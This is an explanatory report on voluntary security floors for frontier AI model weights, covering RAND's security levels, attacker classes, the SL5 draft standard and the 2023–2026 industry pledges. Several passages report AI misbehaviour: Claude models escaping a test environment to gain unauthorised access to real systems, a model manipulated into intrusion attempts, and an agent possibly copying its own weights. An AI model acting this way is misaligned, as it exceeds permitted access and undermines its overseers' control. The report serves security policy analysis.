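# Voluntary industry-wide security floors for frontier AI developers

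## What is a shared security floor, and what would it protect?

A voluntary security floor for frontier AI developers is a minimum level of protection that competing companies agree to meet without a law requiring it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models that are among the most capable available. The floor would protect, above all, the files that contain their strongest models, because a thief who copies those files can run the models without the company's consent and perhaps without its knowledge.

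### Model weights

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with other numbers stored in the model, through a very long series of multiplications and additions, to predict what comes next. The stored numbers are called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions become good. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who worked on the best-known study of how to protect weights, described them as a series of often billions and sometimes trillions of numbers that holds everything the model has learned from its data.

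*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are worth stealing. Producing them takes vast computing power, data and research know-how. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of this and needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, and enough computing power to run it. A competent thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. These prices date from 2024, but training a frontier model still costs far more than running one copy of it.

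A company normally keeps its model's weights on computers it controls, so it can refuse customers' requests, keep records and close accounts. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If someone steals the weights, the company has none of these controls over how the copy is used. The thief can also alter the weights so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, as people already do with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). The company can't recall or update the stolen copy, which will fall behind newer models but remain as capable as it was on the day of the theft.

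RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks quickly became public, but a theft may not, since an intruder can copy the file and leave the original untouched, as Nevo and Lahav warned.

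### Who might steal them

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and compiled 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights. These include exploiting outdated software, bribing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. Many of the methods are within reach of ordinary criminals. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a computer.

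Insiders worried the interviewees most consistently, and recent cases support their concern. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, describes both cases. Neither, as reported there, involved weights. The cases are evidence that insiders can take secrets out of the companies and that foreign interests seek those secrets. Whether insiders could also take weights depends on how tightly a company restricts access to them.

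State services are the hardest attackers to stop and to study. They can spend years on one target and use methods that security experts have not yet seen. RAND's interviewees agreed fairly well on what criminals can do, but much less on what the strongest states can do. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a publicly known state theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

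### Three meanings of "security"

People in AI policy use "security" to mean at least three things. Protecting weights means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying the model. Preventing misuse means keeping people with ordinary access from using the model to do harm. Containing agents means keeping AI systems that act on their own out of computers they aren't authorized to use.

A company can do one of these well and another badly. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, into attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from a wrongly configured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Stronger protection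 of the model weights would not have prevented any of these incidents, because none of them involved theft of the weights.

The jobs overlap in places. An AI agent with wide access inside a company could in principle copy its own weights out, which would make it another insider threat. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, is harder to place. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based companies of using distillation against American frontier models. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, but it doesn't require access to the weights, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value.

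Here, a security floor means a minimum standard for protecting model weights against theft. Company commitments seldom separate this goal from preventing misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a single standard meant both to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of the weights. One recommendation in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, covers harm through both "usage of product surfaces" and "theft of model weights." Combining the two makes sense because someone trying to build a bomb might take either route, but it also makes commitments difficult to compare. A company that improves its filters against dangerous questions can truthfully report progress on "safety and security" without improving the protection of its weights.

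### Pledge, standard, certification, law

A security floor has to specify which models it covers and which attackers it should stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, proposes that frontier companies jointly commit to stronger protection for the riskiest models they use internally. The floor would be high enough to defeat attackers in the second-strongest of RAND's five classes, roughly the routine operations of leading state cyber services. The same floor could take several legal and organisational forms, which differ in who writes the rule, who checks compliance and what happens when a company breaks it.

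| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The companies, sometimes at a government's request | Usually each company itself | Criticism, if outsiders find out |
| Written standard | A standards body, research institute or agency | Nobody, until a contract, certificate or law refers to it | Nothing by itself |
| Audited certification | An industry body | An outside auditor, then a committee of the body | A correction plan, then suspension or loss of the certificate, and public notice |
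| Law | A legislature, with an agency filling in the detail | Government inspectors and testers | Fines, or an order to suspend operations |

The promises companies made at the White House in 2023 and September 2026 are pledges. RAND's security levels, which grade protection by the strongest attacker it should stop, are closer to a written standard, because any company may adopt them but RAND cannot require them to. The rows for certification and law follow two of the models that Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) developed in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* after reviewing US security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also considered an arrangement between the two, in which the federal government buys AI only from developers it has authorised. Such a rule has legal force only for companies that want the contracts.

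Mitch and colleagues rated the likely security from a law as high, from industry certification as medium-low and from self-regulation as low. These ratings are judgements based on other industries and 17 interviews, and nobody has tried a full certification scheme for weight security. They reason that a body that companies can leave at any time has a motive to keep its requirements mild so that they stay. But they also note that companies that help write a rule may take it more seriously, and that the rule is more likely to fit how laboratories work.

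Mitch and colleagues found that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to various standards, including a US government catalogue of security controls, an accountants' audit scheme and RAND's security levels. Two labs can therefore both call their weights well protected and mean quite different things. A shared floor would at least give them a common definition.

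### Why companies might want one

If a foreign intelligence service steals one lab's best model, the lab loses its lead and some of its reputation. Its competitors are also harmed, because they now face a rival that has the model without paying to develop it, and the public may stop trusting any of the labs. People with no stake in the industry may suffer most, if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or help make a weapon.

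A thief could also use a stolen model to attack other labs. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to the company's account in The Indian Express. They told OpenAI what they had found, but a thief whose copy had no safeguards would have no reason to do so.

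A lab that works to prevent these harms bears most of the burden itself. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the practices of both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that serious protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access. Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that such steps could slow model development. Vetting staff delays hiring, and compartmentalizing teams weakens the open research culture that OpenAI and Anthropic use to attract scientists.

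In a hypothetical example, a set of protections costs a lab $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the protections save it an average of $50 million a year, so a lab that considers only its own finances will not adopt them. If the same theft would cost everyone else a further $3 billion, the protections are worth $200 million a year in total, twice what they cost. Part of that cost comes from losing time to competitors, so the protections cost each lab less when every lab accepts the same delay. This is the main reason to want a common floor rather than just better security at one company. Anthropic describes the wider difficulty as a "collective action problem", in which developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue.

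However, there is a reasonable argument that no floor is necessary. A company's weights are among its most valuable property, so it already has a strong incentive to guard them, and the leading labs have the money and engineers to do so. Several have voluntarily published security commitments. In response to critics, OpenAI called protecting its technology a matter of national importance and said it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to work on security infrastructure. A uniform rule would also have drawbacks. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could shut out smaller firms and help foreign competitors who face none, and they concede that there is little precedent showing how a security lapse at a private AI company leads to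 grave public harm. The case for a floor is much weaker if such lapses do little harm to outsiders.

Self-interest gives companies a fairly convincing reason to guard against ordinary thieves, but a weaker one to guard against state attackers. Stopping state attackers costs much more, and the extra spending protects the public at least as much as it protects the company's revenue. Fear of embarrassment also does little to encourage that spending when a theft may never become public. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that with competition so tense AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and other insiders told Reuters that managers had cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. These critics, several of them anonymous, were describing one company, OpenAI, which disputes their account.

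More direct evidence came in December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, which is enough to deter criminals but not a capable state. Reuters could not verify the report (Reuters, in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*), and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the required level.

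All the labs could fall short on security even if their incentives were sound, because some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the needed measures might take five years to put in place. A floor could require only steps that are already possible, but these include the costly ones that a lab in a hurry is most likely to put off.

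A lab defects from a shared security floor when it falls below the agreed standard, openly or in secret, while other labs keep to it. For example, it might keep an old access system because replacing it would delay a training run, or exempt a project that has to ship by spring, without changing its public promise. No theft may come to light for a while, and the lab gains a few weeks on its rivals, who keep paying for protections their customers cannot see. Because no inspector or court enforces a voluntary floor, the other labs have to decide for themselves whether to keep meeting it once they suspect a competitor has stopped.

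## How do security levels measure the protection of model weights?

A promise to protect model weights means little unless it specifies which attackers it covers. A 2024 RAND study proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each pairing a class of attacker with measures that experts think would probably stop it. To define the levels, RAND sorted attackers into classes, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each method, and then worked out the defences.

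### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. They describe a single operation by its people, time and money:

- OC1 is one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but start with access.
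- OC4 is about 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. The leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year.
- OC5 is about 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge. Only the most capable states can do this, and only for a handful of priorities.

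Because the classes describe operations, the same organisation can run operations in several classes. A capable hacking group's untargeted attacks count as OC2, but a campaign it concentrates on one victim counts as OC3. The protection a lab needs therefore depends partly on how badly someone wants its model.

OC3 covers attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 includes the measures for both.

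### How attackers could reach the weights

The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary digital intrusion, such as running malicious code or stealing passwords. The others cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks, physical entry, suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND included a method if there was evidence of its real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to secret uses.

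Many of the examples show attackers avoiding the best-guarded entrance. Thieves exposed financial information on 110 million customers of the retailer Target by going through its heating and air-conditioning system. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier. Improvements in one area therefore don't make up for gaps in another. If a lab guards its main copy of the weights well but leaves a second copy on an ordinary server, the weights are only as safe as that second copy.

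The experts then helped score each method for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and an attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them takes further steps. Tricking an employee into giving up access scores 3 for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 at OC3. Planting a job candidate scores 1 up to OC3, then 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for top-priority ones.

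These scores are rounded expert judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. A low score isn't very reassuring if many attackers try. If ten attackers each had an independent 20 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about nine times in ten.

RAND assigned defences against each attack method to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that method, then adjusted the lists with the experts. By this rule, protection against bribery belongs in SL3 and protection against planted job candidates in SL4. RAND counted eight methods that are probably beyond all attackers up to OC3 but feasible for states, although its summary says about a dozen. A security team that has dealt only with criminals could easily overlook these methods.

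### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 should also have everything from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, regular software updates, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, testing by an outside firm | None specified |
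| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, background checks, attacks staged by an elite outside team | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even in use, a security veto over product decisions | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A fully isolated network, armed guards, highly trusted suppliers | Eight |

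A security layer is independent if it should still hold when all the others fail. Higher security levels require more independent layers because strong attackers are likely to have zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. A lab that expects its attacker to have several zero-days has to assume that some of its defences will fail without warning.

### One attack at four levels

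Suppose a researcher with legitimate access decides to copy a model whose weights take up one terabyte.

At SL2, the lab keeps the weights on its servers and forbids copies on laptops. Researchers must log in with a physical security key, and the system records each access in a log that nobody can edit. But the whole relevant development team may have access, and nothing stops a member from reading the weights. The log might identify a thief afterwards. RAND acknowledges that SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though they are one of the biggest risks at that level.

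At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, which run or further train the model without revealing its weights. The checks have to be strict, because a function that returns one weight at a time would let someone collect them all.
- They can run any code they like on a secure server that releases only a small amount of data.
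- They can work freely in a sealed environment with no network connection, where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

RAND suggests that at most 100 people have limited-output access to the weights, at most 50 have access to the sealed environment, and at most 20 are allowed to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. The lab also checks the backgrounds of all employees, screens those with access every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. In almost 40 per cent of the cases that ended in conviction in a US Defense Department study, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

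For the limited-output server, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher. At that rate, a thief would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers, the maximum number of accounts in RAND's example, could do it together in 20 months. They might not need the whole file, since a compressed copy can work nearly as well, and RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model, a single researcher using the full quota would exceed that limit, so a lab can't just copy the example figures.

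At SL4, the lab uses hardware, such as cables that can carry only so much data, to limit what leaves the protected area through any connection. A researcher can therefore no longer get around the limit by rewriting software. The total allowed out might be 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues can object before someone with several stolen accounts pushes them through overnight. Phones and laptops are not allowed inside, and even two people acting together need further approval to reach the machines. People with direct access go through a reliability programme comparable to the one the US military uses for nuclear weapons personnel. The security team also tests the protected area by running software inside it that keeps trying to get out.

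At SL5, the weights are kept either in a completely isolated network or in specialised hardware modules that can run the model but cannot output the weights. Nobody works with the system alone, whatever their seniority. Several people review any data leaving the isolated network, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. A thief would need accomplices among the reviewers and guards, or a flaw in the hardware.

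### Why the steps above SL3 are so steep

Most SL3 measures are strict versions of what well-run companies already do. At SL4, a lab has to stop relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state attacker may hold many zero-days. RAND therefore wants physical devices to enforce the most important limits, which may require companies to change how they set up their data centres. Standard cloud services probably couldn't meet the requirements. Popular machine learning software probably wouldn't pass the security review either, because it depends on so much code written by others.

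One important SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the rest of the computer cannot read. With the right design, the weights would never appear in readable form outside that area. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would help, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical tampering.

The security team also has to grow, from at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more, to about 100. At least ten need hands-on experience with attackers as capable as states. The team can veto product and workplace decisions, even commercially important ones. A company in a close race will find the veto especially hard to accept, because it matters most when a release is urgent.

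SL5 involves the same kinds of sacrifice, plus technology that did not exist when RAND wrote its report. RAND knew of no working version of the specialised module, which would have to serve customers at scale without ever releasing the weights. It thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the SL5 measures.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into engineering requirements. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and published online in May, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology. The people acknowledged include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the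 National Security Agency, with a note that acknowledgement doesn't imply endorsement.

The group wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that labs are currently likely to automate AI research before they reach SL5.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls leave blanks for organisations to fill in. One, for instance, tells organisations to install vestibules with interlocking doors at locations of their choice. Thiergart and colleagues fill in this blank with every entrance and exit of the areas where SL5 systems operate. A company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

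The draft lists 43 controls, 42 from SP 800-53 and one from NIST's guide to supply chain risk. This count is a poor measure of the size of SL5 because Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect a full standard to include most of the controls in existing high-security rules. Many of the supply chain entries only refer companies to NIST's guidance.

The lab would develop, train and run its SL5 models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the models and run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Physical limits on outgoing bandwidth would make removing the weights impractically slow, even if every other defence failed. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This may make it impossible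 to train a model across several sites.

A lab cannot add these protections at the last minute, for three practical reasons:

- Facilities: engineers have to design shielding into the building to stop equipment leaking information through radio signals. The walls, floor and ceiling also have to form a continuous barrier.
- Hardware: chipmakers must build in memory isolation and tamper protection before they finalise a chip's design. A lab that asks for these features once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation.
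- Workforce: the draft sorts employees into five sensitivity tiers, each with its own vetting and monitoring. Two people from the top tier must always be present in the secure areas. Private companies can't issue government clearances, so they would use a private version of the federal background questionnaire, and the authors doubt that this is enough to stop the strongest states.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly with one type of company in mind, one that is close to fully automating its AI research and whose best model earns more by improving the next model than by answering customers. A company couldn't sell access to its strongest model from a network with no public connections. Under the draft, a company decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and its own security chief may certify the facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification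 as an open question.

### Know-how that can leave in someone's head

All these limits on outgoing data work because the weights are huge. But a better training method may fit into a few lines of code, and an engineer can explain it to a rival in conversation. A lab could therefore reach SL5 for its weights and still lose the knowledge that a competitor needs to build a similar model.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) addresses this problem. It identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how and proposes five "insight security levels", matched to the same classes of attacker. Its main recommendation is compartmentalization, in which few people know the complete method and each group learns only what its work requires. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary corporate practice, and the third adds formal classification of secrets. At the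 top two levels, a lab may have to isolate its facilities and restrict employees' travel, remote work and communication.

Limiting who knows a company's research ideas would hinder its work more than most limits on access to weights, because researchers can often use a model productively without being able to copy it but can't build on an idea they don't know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which ideas justify such limits. A shared security floor is easier to define for weights because everyone can agree on what is being protected.

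### Where the labs stand

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* published an estimate from two unnamed people familiar with the matter that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters report in *Daily Sabah*.

A lab at SL3 should be able to stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders, while a lab just below SL3 fully meets only SL2, which was not meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's August admission about sophisticated insiders is consistent with either position, because an insider working with a foreign intelligence service is more dangerous than the disgruntled employees SL3 is meant to stop.

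The estimate seems plausible but weakly supported. The public cannot examine the assessments behind it, and Anthropic disputes how the reviewers made them, but the company's admission supports the estimate. If the estimate is right, the SL4 floor that *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes for the riskiest internal models would be a full level above the current security of two leading labs.

### Do the levels work as a common yardstick?

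The levels have at least three weaknesses as the basis for an agreement between rivals.

RAND calls its lists of measures for each security level preliminary benchmarks and says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab has to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Two companies could therefore pledge in good faith to reach SL4 and then spend very different amounts on it.

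An ordinary audit cannot prove that a lab has reached a level. An auditor can confirm that a lab has installed the bandwidth limit and screened its staff, but SL4 is defined by whether the system would probably stop a team of 100 with state support. Hiring skilled people to attack the lab is a better test, and RAND recommends it from SL2 upwards. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the lab is secure, since the next attacker may have more time or a better idea, and nobody can realistically stage a test with 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND's lists also apply to five settings, including training, research and the service that customers use, so a single grade for a whole company may conceal a weak spot. For example, a lab might protect the service that customers use very well while its researchers work under looser rules.

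The lists will also become outdated. RAND scored the attacks as of 2024 and marked all five AI-specific methods as likely to change very quickly. AI also reduces the labour that the other attacks require. An attack that needed ten professionals may soon need three people and a capable model, as the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI suggests. Basic defences such as encryption, which is part of RAND's benchmarks from SL1 upwards, may also weaken. In December 2026, according to Daily Sabah, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread.

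A pledge that defines SL3 as stopping a $1 million operation becomes harder to meet every year, because attackers can do more with the same money. If the pledge instead defines SL3 as the 2024 list of measures, a lab can fully comply while its weights become easier to steal.

Even so, the levels are much better than the vague language they could replace. If a lab promises SL3 rather than "robust" security, an employee or inspector could show that the claim is false. They could check, for example, whether any researcher can read the weights directly and how many people can make a copy. Failing such a check is good evidence that a lab has missed the benchmark, although passing doesn't prove that it would stop a criminal syndicate. RAND recommends using the lists this way, to find out whether a lab consistently falls short of what experts expect.

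Companies that agree to a shared security floor mainly need to know whether a rival has fallen below it, so evidence of failure matters more than proof of success. A forgotten copy of the weights on someone's laptop, for example, would show that a company had not met SL2. Companies could make such failures easier to identify by committing to a dated list of measures and stating which models and settings it covers, but someone would still need inside access to check.

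## What have AI companies pledged on security, and have they kept it?

AI companies' joint pledges since 2023 are much looser than a list of measures with deadlines. In 2023 and 2024, companies promised in general terms to protect their model weights. In two more pledges in 2026, they accepted more outside checking, but mainly of how their models behave.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The third, a short paragraph in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers model weights. The companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of certain models as core intellectual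 property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a "robust insider threat detection program" and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

These are sensible precautions, but companies can meet them with very different amounts of effort. If 400 researchers at a lab need the weights for their work, all 400 may have access. The companies promised more on insiders than RAND's SL2 involves, but the detection programme only has to match the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company that guards those carelessly can guard its weights just as carelessly. Each company also decides for itself which environment is appropriate for the weights.

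The paragraph doesn't set a security level or describe the attackers a company should be able to stop. It also sets no deadline, although the companies said they were making the commitments immediately. Nobody audits the protections, and no company has to report on them. The companies promised public reports on their models' abilities, limitations and safety tests, but those reports need not cover weight security. RAND didn't publish its five security levels until 2024, so the companies had no common scale for weight security to cite.

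The promise also covers fewer models than it seems to, because it applies only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The White House gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of models already at that frontier. Read literally, the promise did not cover the weights of GPT-4, even though it was one of the strongest models at the time. A company slightly behind its rivals could also keep training new models without the promise covering any of them.

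The word "unreleased" is ambiguous too. Elsewhere, the document calls GPT-4 and Claude 2 "released" models, although neither model's weights were public. A company could therefore argue that its duty to protect a model's weights ends when it starts selling access to the model. The companies probably didn't mean this, since the stated aim is to prevent "unsanctioned release" of the weights, and customers who use a model online never receive them. On either reading, a company that deliberately publishes a model's weights no longer has to protect them.

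Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called model weights "the most essential part of an AI system". The scope also changed to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. This is a better rule for a shared floor, because a company that trails its competitors also has to protect its next model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

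The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not affect the companies' promises. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether those laws cover enough of the same issues to end the commitments.

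### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations initially agreed to them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Nine of the original sixteen had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, the French company Mistral AI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

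*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) repeats the 2023 promise on weights almost word for word and calls it one of the "current best practices". Like the 2023 promise, it sets no security level. But the signatories also agreed to tie their security to how dangerous their models are. Each would publish a safety framework setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explaining how it would keep risks below them, including through security controls for unreleased weights. If a company could not keep risks below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

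In principle, this is a much stronger promise than the one from 2023. Under it, a lab would base its security level on the harm a stolen model could do. Suppose a lab decides that a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be intolerable in the hands of criminals. It then has to be confident that criminals can't steal the model, which implies roughly SL3 protection. If it can't provide that protection, it has promised to stop.

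Each company sets its own thresholds, so a lab that regards fewer outcomes as intolerable, or thinks its model less capable of causing them, is committed to less protection. Signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain why, and some have changed it substantially. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

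The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Much of what an outsider would want to know about weight security falls under that exception. The companies should still share those details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. This could have given officials a private view of each lab's security, but the companies did not agree on a schedule or format for sharing.

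### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The document is a single page and describes four layers of control:

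- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
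- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

None of the Accord's four layers mentions model weights or theft. The Western Journal, a conservative American outlet, quotes all four in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). "Cybersecurity" in the Accord refers to what the models can do, so a company meets that part by testing whether its model can find flaws in other people's software. A lab could follow all four layers without examining whether a thief could copy the model from its own servers.

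The promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" is about containing agents, and it applies to the incidents in which Claude models got out of a test environment. It would help protect model weights only if an agent tried to copy its own, and it would not protect them from a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service.

All six companies in the Accord had already promised to secure model weights, and the Accord doesn't cancel those promises. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in July 2023, Nvidia in September 2023 and xAI in Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both the July 2023 and Seoul pledges, are not among the six.

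In 2023 the companies agreed to have outside experts help test their models, but they did not commit to audits of their safeguards. The Accord adds such an audit, which is an improvement, but it has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could hire six auditors who examine different things and reach conclusions that can't be compared. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires publication of the findings. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

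The six companies also agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices" for safety, and they could use those meetings to write a security floor for model weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a self-regulatory body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that might also write one.

### Deadlines for the Accord

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December 2026, when officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will implement its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee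 meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

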